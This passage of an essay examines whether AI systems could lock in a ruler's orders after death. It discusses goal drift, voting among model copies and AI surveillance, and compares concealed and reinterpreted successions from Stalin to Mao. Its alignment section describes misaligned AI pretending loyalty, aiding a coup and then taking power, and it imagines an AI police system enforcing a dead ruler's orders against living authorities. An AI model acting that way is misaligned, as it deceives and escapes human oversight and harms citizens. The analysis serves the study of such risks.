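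Davidson and colleagues also consider training AI to infer what a rule's author meant. They object that this would give the author far too much power, because the system might act on intentions that nobody else could find in the text. A ruler might see that as an advantage.

### What a majority vote can correct

Another safeguard is to have several copies decide the same case and take the majority view. If each copy errs independently with probability *p*, a majority of three is wrong only when at least two copies err on the same case, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. With an error rate of 1% per copy, this is about 0.03%. For a majority of five, it is about 0.001%. If the police make a thousand decisions a day, one copy makes about ten mistakes a day, a majority of three makes one every three or four days, and a majority of five makes one about every hundred days.

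Voting among copies of a model works only if the copies make mistakes independently. Identical models have the same training and therefore the same blind spots. Suppose the model has come across a certain folk tune only in satirical videos, and mourners sing it at the president's grave. All five copies would take the song as mockery and vote to arrest the mourners. A thousand copies would vote the same way, and their agreement would look like strong confirmation.

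Even a small proportion of shared mistakes removes most of the benefit. The last column below assumes that each copy still errs in 1% of cases, but that in a tenth of those, or 0.1% of all cases, every copy makes the same mistake.

| Copies voting | Error rate if all mistakes are independent | Error rate if a tenth of mistakes are common to all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
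| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

The rate in the last column never falls below 0.1%, however many copies vote. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that voting can eliminate drift that is effectively random, and they would give the voters slightly different backgrounds. Models from different developers would probably share fewer blind spots, but they would also be more likely to disagree about what the president meant by "insult", which a vote is poorly suited to settle.

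### A small risk every year

Suppose an institution has a 1% chance each year of permanently losing its original goal, for whatever reason. The chance that it still has the goal after *n* years is 0.99 raised to the power *n*, which is about 90% after ten years, 50% after 69, and one in 23,000 after a thousand. To have an even chance of keeping the goal for a million years, the scale Finnveden and colleagues have in mind, the institution would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million.

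A dead president's order can tolerate far more risk. With a 6.7% yearly risk of failure, it would have even odds of lasting ten years, and a 1% yearly risk hardly matters over a month. So even well-founded doubts that AI could hold a goal fixed for millions of years don't show that it couldn't do so for the rest of a teenager's prison sentence.

The calculation also assumes that the risk never changes. MacAskill thinks rulers could keep reducing it, and he calls the result "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are likely to hold power for ten years would use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. If a yearly risk of 1% halved every decade, the chance of never losing the goal would be about 82%.

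In MacAskill's example, living leaders handle the security. After the ruler's death, the AI system would have to improve its own safeguards with nobody to approve the changes. It might weaken them by mistake if it is free to rewrite them, but otherwise the risk stays roughly where the ruler left it.

### Assumptions and confidence

The argument does not require superhuman AGI, and Finnveden and colleagues think systems well below human level in some areas might be enough. They also do not claim that stability would be feasible as soon as human-level AI arrived, since developers might need more time to make the AI stable.

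The argument also assumes that developers have learned to align such systems. For the longest time scales, it assumes military and economic dominance that is uncontested at least at the start. The president of a mid-sized country could not achieve that level of dominance.

Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption "solid". They are somewhat less certain that the institution could align its AI systems and keep them aligned. They know of no credible objection to total stability but cannot rule out every source of drift, though they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could choose to stagnate, giving up growth and new technology.

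### If alignment fails

Developers might never learn to give AI systems the goals they intend, and today's methods are still imperfect. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had solved this problem, but argued that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. The systems need not be smarter than people, so human-level testers can understand what they are doing. A dominant institution can ban rival AI, which lets it use slow and expensive methods. Its systems' values can also differ slightly from its own, as long as the systems get the important cases right.

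This reply is weaker for a ruler without global dominance. A country with hostile neighbours would find it risky to use slow, carefully checked AI if the neighbours use faster systems. Rough accuracy may be enough to enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, because the worst violations are obvious, but it is less likely to be enough for a ban on insults, where most cases are borderline.

If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems would most likely end up ruling the world. Davidson and colleagues add that such systems might pretend to be loyal, help someone carry out a coup and later take power for themselves. The country might well then have no living person in charge, but it would not be following the dead ruler's orders.

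### Telling drift from correct application

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that long-lived AI would have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) pointed out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, he wrote, but it "consistently rots". He also saw good reasons to doubt that an AI system's values would form a separate module that learning leaves untouched.

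Finnveden and colleagues accept that values may not be separable, so they rely on resets and fresh judges. This is a good reply as far as the values themselves are concerned, since an AI, unlike a firm's founder, can be restored to an earlier state. However, software often stops working properly because its surroundings have changed, and restoring the original program doesn't reverse those changes.

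If the February copy and the working system disagree in June, the working system may have drifted, or it may have information the copy lacks. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that drift is likely if the new decision contradicts something the original system stated clearly, or if the original system, given a fair summary, would conclude that its successor had broken a rule that the original treated as absolute.

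They admit that a summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible, so the original system should object only when it is very sure. It is hard to settle how sure it should be without the president. If it objects too readily, it will block sensible responses to anything new, but if it hardly ever objects, the definition of an insult could widen a little each year without any single step looking like a violation. Researchers have begun to measure drift in current AI agents, but this requires an agreed record of the original goal.

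An institution that feared drift enough could avoid the difficulty by refusing to consider troublesome arguments, or by halting philosophy and technology. Even an incoherent set of values could survive that way. But this would require control over what everyone else was inventing, which a single country does not have.

### Whether a ruler would want it

Finnveden and colleagues concede that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an extremely stable institution around a goal they could never change themselves. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that locking in today's best guesses forever risks preserving errors that nobody can yet see. A cautious ruler might respond by adding an expiry date to the orders. In his 2025 essay, MacAskill allows that even a global dictator might later reflect or give up power, but he thinks extensive reflection is less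 likely in someone who never has to hear an opposing view.

A ruler who keeps control of a system for life can still leave it unchangeable. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of particular people. The president's police system is an example. It keeps ministers and rivals from interfering while the president lives, and becomes unchangeable only when the president dies. The president may never have wanted to rule after death and may just have put off naming a successor.

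Some rulers would want a system that outlived them. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind or training a close imitation of himself, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders left it alone. But Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of a human brain might come into conflict, because each would pursue its own happiness. A regime run by copies of Stalin might therefore be unstable if each copy wanted to be in charge.

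### Rivals at home and abroad

Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could, in the extreme, assign a loyal AI system to watch every person who might oppose it. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or perhaps more, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 20 million people round the clock would cost about $1.75 trillion a year. They cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At those rates, the annual cost after ten years would be between about $6 billion and $290 billion, so it could remain prohibitively expensive or become comparable to an ordinary police budget. They doubt that an institution would need to watch people that closely.

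Foreign countries are harder to deal with. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before Germany lost the war. Outsiders can also weaken a regime by example. Finnveden and colleagues report Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Foreign prosperity presumably wouldn't make an AI police service less loyal, so replacing officials with AI would protect a regime from loss of faith much better than from military defeat.

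Finnveden and colleagues largely avoid the problem of invasion by assuming that the regime is dominant. MacAskill thinks a single country could also lock in its institutions at home. This would last indefinitely only if the country later became dominant or kept a stable share of global power. Technology that gave defence a large advantage over attack would help, though he acknowledges that past advantages of this kind, such as castles and trenches, were temporary.

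Hanson doubted that any single power would take over the world in this way. He also worried about MacAskill's remedies, because a central authority strong enough to limit competition between countries might itself cause lock-in.

A foreign government that wanted the arrests to stop could end them without invading if the president's country imports its chips. It could block the sale of replacements, and the system would run only until too many of the old chips had failed.

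## Rulers whose death or incapacity was concealed

Governments and armies have run for a time under leaders who were dead or unconscious, while most of the people obeying them believed otherwise. These cases are the closest historical parallels to the hypothetical president whose police keep making arrests after the president's stroke. In each case, somebody kept issuing instructions, and it matters a great deal whether those instructions were the ruler's own.

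### Stalin, March 1953

In the early hours of Sunday 1 March 1953, Stalin said goodnight to four of his lieutenants, Georgy Malenkov, Lavrenti Beria, Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin, at his dacha outside Moscow. He normally called for tea or breakfast by noon, but that day he didn't. The historian Joshua Rubenstein recounts in *The Death of Stalin* that the guards had strict orders not to enter his rooms without an invitation, so they waited. At about ten that night they decided to use a packet of mail from the Kremlin as a pretext for going in, since showing Stalin his mail was part of their job. They sent an elderly maid because they thought she would startle him least, and she found him on the floor, unable to speak. In another version, a guard took the mail in.

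Stalin's guards rang the minister of state security, who was too frightened to give instructions and told them to try Malenkov and Beria. Beria ordered them to tell nobody. He and Malenkov came to the dacha at about three in the morning, announced that Stalin was sleeping normally, and left. The leaders did not send for doctors until Monday morning. *The doctors' stroke of luck* (Medvedev, 1996) points out that the doctors were then told, falsely, that Stalin had worked at his desk into the early hours of Monday and that staff had found him at seven. The false story hid a delay of nearly a day.

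Rubenstein thinks the leaders most likely understood that something serious had happened and preferred to let Stalin die. But he allows that they may have hesitated because summoning a doctor was risky if Stalin turned out to be asleep. In January the regime had announced the "Doctors' Plot", a supposed conspiracy of mostly Jewish physicians to murder Soviet leaders, and Stalin had ordered his own doctors arrested.

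The public learned of Stalin's stroke early on Wednesday 4 March. In the official text, printed in The Current Digest of the Soviet Press as *Announcement of Stalin’s Illness and Death* (1953), the leadership placed him in his Moscow apartment and referred to his "temporary withdrawal" from state and party work. The doctors had told Malenkov on 3 March that death was inevitable. He replied that he hoped they could keep Stalin alive long enough, which one doctor took to mean long enough to organise a new government.

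Stalin had been helpless for four days when his successors formed a new government, about an hour before he died. The Communist Party's minutes, published as the CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Protocol, 'Record of Proceedings of the Joint Meeting'* (1953), show that the meeting ran from 8 to 8.40 in the evening on 5 March. Malenkov told the assembled officials that the country could not suffer "even one hour of interruption in leadership". He became head of government, Beria took a merged ministry of police and state security, and Vyacheslav Molotov, whom Stalin had pushed aside, got the foreign ministry back. Stalin's name stayed at the top of the list of members of the Presidium, the party's ruling body. He died at 9.50. Until the minutes came out in the 1990s, the accepted account put the meeting on the following day, after his death.

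At the end of the meeting, Malenkov, Beria and Khrushchev were assigned to put Stalin's papers in order, which gave three of his heirs control of the best evidence of what he had wanted.

Stalin's successors soon reversed several of his policies. According to Tikhonov's *The End of the Gulag*, Beria issued directives closing the Doctors' Plot and the other prominent political cases in the week after Stalin's death. An amnesty followed on 27 March, and over three months the camps released about 1.5 million people, some 60 per cent of all prisoners. On 4 April *Pravda* reported that security officials had used illegal methods to extract false confessions from the doctors. The CIA's *The Reversal of the Doctors' Plot and Its Immediate Aftermath* (1953), an intelligence study written that July, also describes the reversal of a purge in Georgia and a softer line abroad, including a compromise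 over Korean War prisoners. Its analysts suspected that most Soviet leaders had wanted such a foreign policy for some time and that Stalin had ruled it out.

Tikhonov makes a similar argument about the amnesty. He thinks three weeks was too short to plan it, so a plan must already have existed, and he found one. In 1951 a deputy interior minister had proposed moving 1.8 million prisoners from the camps into exile. The mix of offences among those prisoners closely matches the mix among those freed in 1953. Theft of public property, for instance, accounted for 35 per cent of the prisoners on the 1951 list and 33 per cent of those freed. But the ministry had rejected the proposal, largely on economic grounds, and Tikhonov doesn't show that Stalin ever saw it. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Release of Prisoners from the GULAG* also mentions a precedent for the amnesty, an older Russian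 custom of granting amnesties when a tsar died.

### Kim Jong Il, December 2011

According to North Korea, Kim Jong Il died of a heart attack at 8.30 a.m. on Saturday 17 December 2011. State media announced his death at noon on Monday, fifty-one and a half hours later. In 1994, the government had concealed the death of his father, Kim Il Sung, for more than 34 hours.

Even South Korea's intelligence service failed to discover the secret. Lee (2011) reported in *Seoul admits intelligence failure* that South Korea's president flew to Japan for a summit four hours after Kim's death and still did not know about it on Monday morning, when he celebrated his seventieth birthday. The director of the country's intelligence service first heard the news from North Korean television, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *In death, a clueless government*.

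On the Saturday, North Korean media reported that Kim had visited a refurbished department store. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Kim Jong Il death life sowing divisions South Korea* observes that this apparently helped to obscure the news of his death. Brookings' *The Death of Kim Jong Il* dates the visit to 15 December, so the reports described a real event but were misleading because of when they appeared.

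Much less is known about what happened inside the leadership during those two days. Naharnet's *N. Korea's Leader Issues First Army Order* relays a South Korean news agency's report that Kim Jong Il's son, Kim Jong Un, ordered all military units to stop exercises and return to base shortly before the death was announced. If so, the son was commanding the army while his father was still officially alive. The report relies on one unnamed official in Seoul, whose government had just failed to detect the death. Today quoted Bader, a former adviser to President Obama, who feared an unstable transition "in which no one is in charge" and in which it would be even less clear who controlled the nuclear programme. If the report of the army order is right, someone was in charge when the death was announced.

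Kim Jong Il's main policy, which put the military first, stayed in place after his death. *North Korea*, a news report from the days before the funeral, describes Jang, the new leader's uncle and most influential adviser, appearing in a general's uniform for the first time. The leadership soon claimed to be following Kim Jong Il's last instructions. But his son could have dropped the policy, so this was a case of regime survival.

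### Mullah Omar, 2013 to 2015

Mullah Omar founded the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan until 2001 and then fought the government that replaced it. On 15 July 2015, nearly 27 months after he died, the movement published the annual Eid message under his name. It contained a religious argument for negotiating with the enemy. *Afghan Taliban leader backs peace talks with Kabul*, a report by the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, quotes the message's promise that in this process "I will unwaveringly defend our legal rights".

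Two weeks later the Afghan government announced that Mullah Omar had died in 2013. The Taliban confirmed the death the next day but gave no date, saying only that his health had declined during the last fifteen days of his life (Gul, 2015, *Taliban Confirms Mullah Omar's Death; Peace Talks Postponed*). The date, 23 April 2013, appeared a month later, deep in an official biography of the new leader, Akhtar Mansour, who had long been Omar's deputy (Dawn, *Afghan Taliban admit covering up Mullah Omar's death*). According to International Business Times, the Taliban said that several members of the leading council, together with religious scholars, had decided to conceal the death.

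These people used Omar's name because it could settle arguments. Lowy Institute's *Mullah Omar dead Afghanistan peace talks under threat if news confirmed* explains that the Eid message smoothed over a dispute between the Taliban's office in Qatar and its leaders in Pakistan. It also cites Vali Nasr, a former State Department adviser, who thought that no Taliban decision was legitimate without Omar. The institute thinks this may be exaggerated, but agrees that Omar's followers saw him as a moral arbiter. A faction that wanted talks could therefore gain more by endorsing them in the dead Omar's name than in its own.

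It is hard to name an order of Omar's that was still being carried out after his death. The war continued, but the men fighting it had their own reasons. The Afghanistan Analysts Network's *From Mullah Omar to Mansur* describes him as leader "literally in name only" for many years, with no obvious role beyond the messages. People in Kandahar and Quetta knew roughly where he was until 2009, when news of him stopped. Others were probably making the decisions well before he died, so the council had very little to take over.

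After Mullah Omar's death became public, the endorsement lost its value. Pakistan postponed the second round of talks, as RFE/RL's *Afghan peace talks 'postponed'* (2015) reported. Many insurgents accused the leadership of deceiving them, and Tempo's *Taliban Leader Mullah Omar Died 2 Years Ago* noted new doubts about whether the Taliban's negotiators had ever had any authority.

### Salazar, 1968 to 1970

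In Portugal, the ruler himself was deceived. António de Oliveira Salazar had been prime minister since 1932 when he fell and hit his head in August 1968. Surgeons operated in September, and he then had a severe stroke. Late that month the president, Américo Tomás, publicly appointed a law professor, Marcelo Caetano, to replace him.

Salazar then recovered enough to hold a conversation. The people around him reportedly never told him that he had lost his office, and his old ministers visited and talked as if government business still needed his attention. In 1969 he gave an interview to the French newspaper *L'Aurore* in which he spoke as though he were still governing. It is uncertain how far he believed this, since he may have been playing along with his visitors. He died in July 1970.

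None of this put any of Salazar's orders into effect. Caetano continued Salazar's wars in the African colonies and kept the political police under a new name, but he let some prominent opponents come home. He could have changed more if he had wanted to and the generals had agreed. Army officers overthrew him in 1974.

The case suggests how people might deceive an AI system they could not reset. If the invented president's police system rejected every new instruction, engineers who controlled its inputs could leave it running on fake camera feeds and arrest reports while another system policed the country. This would work only if they also controlled the patrols and the border gates.

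### Bouteflika, 2013 to 2019

Abdelaziz Bouteflika, the president of Algeria, had a stroke in April 2013 and spent about eighty days in French hospitals. His government admitted that he was ill but hid how much he could still do. He won a fourth term in 2014 without campaigning in person and voted from a wheelchair. After that, Algerians rarely saw him and did not hear him give a speech, but decrees still carried his signature and officials read out his letters to the nation.

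In November 2015, nineteen public figures, including some old allies, asked to meet Algeria's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, because they doubted that he was behind the decisions issued in his name. Many Algerians suspected that his brother Saïd was making them. Bouteflika received some foreign visitors, however, and he may have made some of the decisions himself. Iranians faced similar uncertainty about Mojtaba Khamenei in 2026.

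A statement in Bouteflika's name in February 2019 announced that he would seek a fifth term. Huge protests followed, and in March another letter withdrew his candidacy and postponed the election. On 2 April the army chief, Ahmed Gaïd Salah, demanded that he leave office immediately, and dismissed a statement issued in the president's name the day before as the work of people with no constitutional authority. Bouteflika resigned that evening. Gaïd Salah had an obvious interest in discrediting the president's circle, but he had also served alongside it for years.

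### Who acquires the decisions

| Ruler | What others hid, and for how long | Who decided meanwhile | What became of the ruler's orders | How the secret ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin | His stroke, from the public, for more than two days | Malenkov, Beria and a few colleagues | His heirs reversed several major policies within about a month | They announced it while arranging the succession |
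| Kim Jong Il | His death, from the public and foreign governments, for just over two days | Uncertain; reportedly his son | His military-first policy continued under his son | State media announced it |
| Mullah Omar | His death, from followers and enemies, for over two years | His deputy and members of the council | No specific order is known to have continued | The Afghan government announced it |
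| Salazar | His dismissal, reportedly from Salazar himself, for about 22 months | Caetano | Caetano kept most policies by choice | Salazar died |
| Bouteflika | The extent of his disability, from the public, for about six years | Disputed; possibly Bouteflika in part, with relatives, aides and generals | Decrees continued, but their authorship is uncertain | Protests and the army forced him out |

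Concealing a ruler's death or incapacity mainly keeps the ruler's name in use. It does not ensure that the ruler's orders survive. Omar, for example, was credited with a new position on peace talks after he had died. Whoever controls access to the ruler can use the name for anything the audience will believe, including the opposite of what the ruler wanted.

The people around Stalin and Omar also had their own reasons for keeping the secret. Stalin's lieutenants wanted to agree on who would get which office before anyone else could interfere, and Omar's council wanted to hold its movement together. Stalin's lieutenants gained little by pretending once they had settled the succession, so their concealment was only a short stage in handing power to living people.

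How long a ruler's death or incapacity can be concealed seems to depend partly on how visible the ruler was before. Nobody had seen Omar in public since 2001, so his followers were used to written messages. Stalin could perhaps have gone unseen for longer than he did. From August 1951 to February 1952 he lived in the south without telling the country, and a light burned in his Kremlin office every night. His heirs already knew how to make him seem present, but they evidently preferred taking over his posts to hiding his condition.

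An AI police service that identifies its president only by a fingerprint and a passphrase is in much the same position as Omar's commanders, who received messages they couldn't check. Human commanders may stop obeying when their leader dies, so the leader's circle has to hide the death just to keep things as they are. But if the AI system will keep following its old orders regardless, the president's aides need to hide the death only if they want to stop the arrests or add their own enemies to the list. AI that forges voices and images could help them hide it.

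These five cases can't show how often a ruler's death or incapacity is concealed. All of them are known because the secret came out, or at least aroused enough suspicion to start a public argument. A successful concealment would be missing from the record, so nobody can say how long the best ones last. The record may also leave out the strongest evidence that orders can outlast a ruler. People notice a hidden death when the heirs quarrel or policy changes suddenly, and they would have far less to notice if the staff simply kept following the dead ruler's last orders.

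The inside accounts are also weak evidence. Khrushchev is a main source for the nights at the dacha, and he had strong reason to discredit Beria, whose execution he later defended. The account that contradicts him on several points comes from a theatre guard who was not there but claimed to have spoken to Stalin's bodyguards.

### Orders that ran on fear or habit

Living people didn't take over every decision at once. For about ten hours on 1 March, from the time Stalin normally called for breakfast until the guards sent in the maid, his instruction not to enter kept everybody out of his rooms. Nobody was misusing his name. The guards knew what might happen to anyone who broke the order, and only Stalin, who was lying on the floor inside, could safely lift it. This was order survival on a very small scale, and it harmed Stalin himself by keeping help from him.

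Some historians doubt this story. Smithsonian magazine's *The True Story of the Death of Stalin* quotes Zhores and Roy Medvedev, who thought it would not have been normal for the staff to be afraid of going in or phoning Stalin. If they are right, somebody may have told the guards to wait. Even on the usual account, Stalin's order explains only the delay before he was found. Beria and Malenkov, who were there, then delayed the call to the doctors for hours by insisting that he was asleep.

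Some of Stalin's policies also continued for a while out of habit. On the day the leadership repudiated the Doctors' Plot, a Communist journal published an article praising Lydia Timashuk, the informer in the case, as a model of vigilance. The government had just cancelled her medal. Presumably the editors had prepared the March issue under the old line and nobody had warned them of the change.

Tens of thousands of prisoners were building Stalin's Arctic railway between Salekhard and Igarka, a distance of some 1,200 kilometres. Goble (2026), in *Stalin’s Horrific Plan for Great Northern Railway Cancelled within Weeks of His Death*, summarises a Russian commentator's account that Stalin's successors cancelled the project almost immediately. Presidential Library's *The construction of the "Dead Road"* dates the decree that halted construction to 10 November 1953, eight months after his death,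 and adds that work had been slowing since 1951. If the later date is right, the project continued after his death for longer than the Doctors' Plot did. But his successors could have halted it at any time in those eight months, and they needed only a decree to do so.

Rubenstein's *The Last Days of Stalin* retells the poet Yevgeny Yevtushenko's memory of the crush at Stalin's lying-in-state, when the crowd in a Moscow square was pressing people to death against a row of army trucks. He and others begged the soldiers to move the trucks, but the soldiers refused because they had no instructions to do so. Khrushchev later put the number of deaths at 109, and other estimates run to hundreds or more. The soldiers' orders came from living officials, not from Stalin, but their refusal weakens the assumption that people will reliably drop an order once its effects are plainly terrible.

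People carried out every order in these cases, and they had ways of bending them. The guards at the dacha never disobeyed Stalin outright, but they worried, conferred, and remembered an exception that allowed someone to bring in the mail. *Smithsonian magazine* mentions that sensors in Stalin's rooms had detected no movement, so an AI guard would have had evidence by early afternoon that something was wrong. It might have gone in then if it was trying to do what Stalin would have wanted, but if it followed his words literally, it could have waited outside indefinitely for an invitation.

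## Governments that promised to follow a dead ruler

Spain, China and North Korea each lost a dictator whose successors publicly promised to keep following him. Everyone knew the man was dead and could, at least in principle, compare later policy with what he had said, which Mullah Omar's followers could not. The successors still got rid of the orders they disliked. Spain's amended them lawfully and China's reinterpreted them, while North Korea's quoted them selectively for years and then deleted them. An AI system enforcing the same orders could have stopped some of these methods much more easily than others.

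### Spain: amendment by the dictator's own rules

General Francisco Franco, who had ruled Spain since the civil war of 1936 to 1939, spent years preparing for his death. Payne (2007), in *¿Tardofranquismo o pretransición?*, describes a plan to build institutions that could outlive him with only secondary changes. In 1969 Franco named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor. In his acceptance speech, *Palabras del Príncipe don Juan Carlos de Borbón*, the prince said he had just sworn loyalty to Franco and to the principles of the Movement, the regime's only party.

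Franco liked to say that everything was "tied up and well tied up". Sánchez Navarro (1990), in *The Political Transition of the Francoist Cortes*, places the phrase in the will Franco left in 1975, but a newspaper had already used it to headline a 1973 editorial, *Atado, y bien atado*.

The plan also relied on Admiral Luis Carrero Blanco, Franco's closest adviser, who became prime minister in June 1973 and seemed likely to hold the new king to the system. The Basque separatist group ETA killed him with a bomb that December. Nobody can know whether he would have tried to stop the reforms of 1976, or could have. Franco had no way to replace him with an identical adviser, whereas a ruler who relied on an AI system might have a second copy of it.

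When Franco died on 20 November 1975, officials followed his order on the succession exactly. The Regency Council summoned the Cortes, Franco's parliament, to hear Juan Carlos's oath and proclaim him king. The council's decree appears in the Ministerio de la Presidencia's *El Mensaje de la Corona*.

The rest of Franco's plan contradicted itself. His constitution was a set of Fundamental Laws he had issued between 1938 and 1967. Under a 1958 law, the regime's basic principles were "permanent and immutable", yet article 10 of the Succession Law set out how to change a Fundamental Law. In July 1976 the king made Adolfo Suárez, a former general secretary of the Movement, prime minister. Suárez used the article 10 procedure for his Political Reform Bill, which replaced the Cortes with a parliament chosen mainly by universal suffrage.

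The Cortes debated the bill from 16 to 18 November 1976, and the arguments are in the official record, Cortes Españolas' *Diario de las Sesiones del Pleno* (1976). Miguel Primo de Rivera, whose uncle had founded the Falange, Spain's fascist party, presented the bill. He declared his devotion to Franco and said article 10 meant nobody could accuse the reformers of breaking the law. Blas Piñar, a leading opponent, answered that if Franco was unrepeatable, as his admirers liked to say, they should respect his work, and that to undo it was to accept an inheritance in order to squander it. Opponents also argued that every member had sworn to uphold the principles, so only people who had never sworn could change them.

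According to Sánchez Navarro, the reformers replied that the 1958 law was one of several Fundamental Laws, despite the words "permanent and immutable". They also thought their oath allowed reform, because they had sworn to respect the whole system, including its reform procedure.

The bill needed two-thirds of the members present. Of the 497 present, 425 voted for it, 93 more than required, while 59 voted against and 13 abstained. According to Contreras's *Victoria de la democracia*, another 34 were absent. In the popular vote on 15 December, 97.4 per cent were in favour, on a turnout of 77.7 per cent, according to MDWiki's *1976 Spanish political reform referendum*. The text that Boletín Oficial del Estado (1976) printed for voters ends by giving the new act the rank of a Fundamental Law, so Franco's system ended through an addition to his own constitution.

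In Sánchez Navarro's account, the Cortes voted so heavily to abolish itself partly because of how Franco had built it. Many members held their seats through posts that the government could take away, and they were not used to opposing it on anything important. After Franco's death, they obeyed Suárez's government. Self-interest also helped. About 80 members won seats in the 1977 elections, while Sánchez Navarro finds that Piñar was the only no voter who later won one. Military members were less willing to support the bill, and only 14 of the 28 voted for it.

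An AI system trained to uphold the Fundamental Laws would have faced the same contradiction, and it might well have approved the vote, since article 10 was as much Franco's order as the principles were. To block the reform, it would have needed one instruction that ranked the principles above the amendment procedure and another that stopped anyone from using the procedure to change the ranking. A living dictator has reason to avoid such rules, because he may want to revise the principles himself. He could keep that option by reserving the power to amend for himself and having it end at his death. The invented president's police system has the same effect, perhaps by accident.

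Even then, the AI system could not have kept the principles in force just by refusing to recognise the vote, because Suárez's government could have printed ballot papers and held the referendum anyway. To stop it, the system would have needed enough control of the police or the army to close polling stations. It would also have been acting against a king whom Franco had chosen, and whom it might reasonably have treated as its new principal.

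### China: deciding what Mao had meant

Mao Zedong died in September 1976. On 7 February 1977, the two main official newspapers and the Communist Party's theoretical journal published a joint editorial containing what became known as the "Two Whatevers". In the 8964 Museum's translation, the editorial committed the party to upholding "whatever policy decisions Chairman Mao made" and following "whatever instructions Chairman Mao gave". Taken literally, this promised to keep all his standing orders in force.

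Before China's new leaders published their promise to uphold all of Mao's decisions, Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, had arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies, together known as the "Gang of Four". Mao's last decision about the leadership's membership had been to remove Deng Xiaoping from office and have the party denounce him. Teiwes and Sun (2023), in *CCP Ideology, 1976-1980*, cite an internal party document showing that the leaders secretly agreed on 6 January 1977 to reverse that decision and bring Deng back, a month before they published the promise.

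Teiwes and Sun reject the usual account, adopted by the party in 1981, that Hua used the Two Whatevers to keep Deng out of office. They report that the drafters added the phrase late, and that the editorial was mainly meant to make officials study two speeches, one by Hua on economic development and one that Mao gave in 1956, before his most radical campaigns. Deng admired the 1956 speech more than anything else Mao had written. The phrase vanished from the press within eleven days. Much of their evidence comes from interviews held decades later, often with people on one side of the old disputes, but the January decision is better documented and is hard to reconcile with a plot to stop Deng's return. On their reading, the promise was meant to calm people who still revered Mao and had just seen his widow arrested.

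Deng attacked the Two Whatevers in a private talk in May 1977, arguing that nobody could mechanically apply what Mao had said about one question, place or time to another (Deng 1977, *The “Two Whatevers” Do Not Accord With Marxism*). He added that Mao had often admitted to being wrong, and that Mao had said he would be happy if future generations rated his work as 70 per cent achievements and 30 per cent mistakes. Anyone who followed whatever Mao said would therefore have to accept that some of it was mistaken. Deng also acknowledged his personal stake, saying that if the Two Whatevers were correct, nothing could justify his own rehabilitation.

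Deng wanted the party to follow Mao Zedong Thought "as an integral whole" instead. This gave the leadership far more freedom than picking out single sentences, although it sounds more faithful. Teiwes and Sun observe that the leaders could use the new formula to justify any policy, because they decided what counted as a comprehensive and accurate understanding of Mao.

In May 1978, intellectuals at the party's main training school went further, arguing in an article that practice is the sole criterion of truth. If a policy failed in practice, it was wrong, even if Mao had ordered it. They could present this as loyalty, since Mao had taught for decades that theory must be joined to practice. Wang Dongxing, who oversaw propaganda and had once headed Mao's bodyguard, reacted angrily and tried to suppress the argument. The dispute was serious for about seven weeks, but he failed, and a party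 conference accepted the argument at the end of the year. In its 1981 resolution on party history, the Central Committee called the Cultural Revolution, the violent campaign of Mao's last decade, a grave error for which Mao was chiefly responsible. It judged his achievements greater than his mistakes and defined Mao Zedong Thought to exclude the mistakes.

Whether an AI system would have blocked any of this depends on how it interpreted its orders. If the party had put one in charge of appointments and told it to apply Mao's decisions literally, it would have needed a rule for choosing between his statements, because he had contradicted himself over the years. If the rule had been to follow his latest statement, Deng would have stayed out of office.

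A system that tried to do what Mao would have wanted could have been open to Deng's argument. The 70–30 remark, if Deng reported it correctly, is evidence of Mao's wishes. But it doesn't identify which of Mao's actions made up the 30 per cent that were mistakes, and Mao had given no sign before he died that dismissing Deng was one of them. The system could have prevented the reinterpretation only if it had decided for itself which actions were mistakes, a power that Deng and his colleagues wanted for themselves, and if officials had been unable to overrule it.

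### North Korea: selective quotation

Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder, died on 8 July 1994. Three days later his son and heir, Kim Jong Il, began a series of talks to senior officials. The state published them in English in Kim Jong Il's *Comrade Kim Il Sung Is the Eternal President of Our Republic* (2022). Colleagues had suggested that he become president, but he refused and proposed abolishing the post so that only his father would ever hold the title. In October 1994, he told officials that their pledge after the founder's death "cannot differ from the one we made in his lifetime". The 1998 constitution abolished the post and named Kim Il Sung eternal president.

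North Koreans call government by a dead leader's wishes and teachings *yuhun* politics, from a word for the instructions a dying person leaves behind. The instructions Kim Jong Il reported from his father were convenient for him. He said his father had repeatedly told him to leave administration and the economy to others and to concentrate on the party and the army, which Kim Jong Il already ran. He also said his father's last request to the army was to loyally support its Supreme Commander, who was Kim Jong Il. Army officers were present for that request, but he cited no witness to the private advice other than himself.

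Kim Jong Il was also selective about which of his father's wishes he acted on. In October 1994 he promised to carry out his father's economic strategy, which put agriculture, light industry and foreign trade first. *North Korea's New Legacy Politics* (Kwon, 2013) describes the "military-first" policy that followed, which favoured the army, if necessary at the expense of the economy. This was during a famine that killed huge numbers of people. Kim justified this policy too as loyalty, arguing that a strong army would protect his father's legacy.

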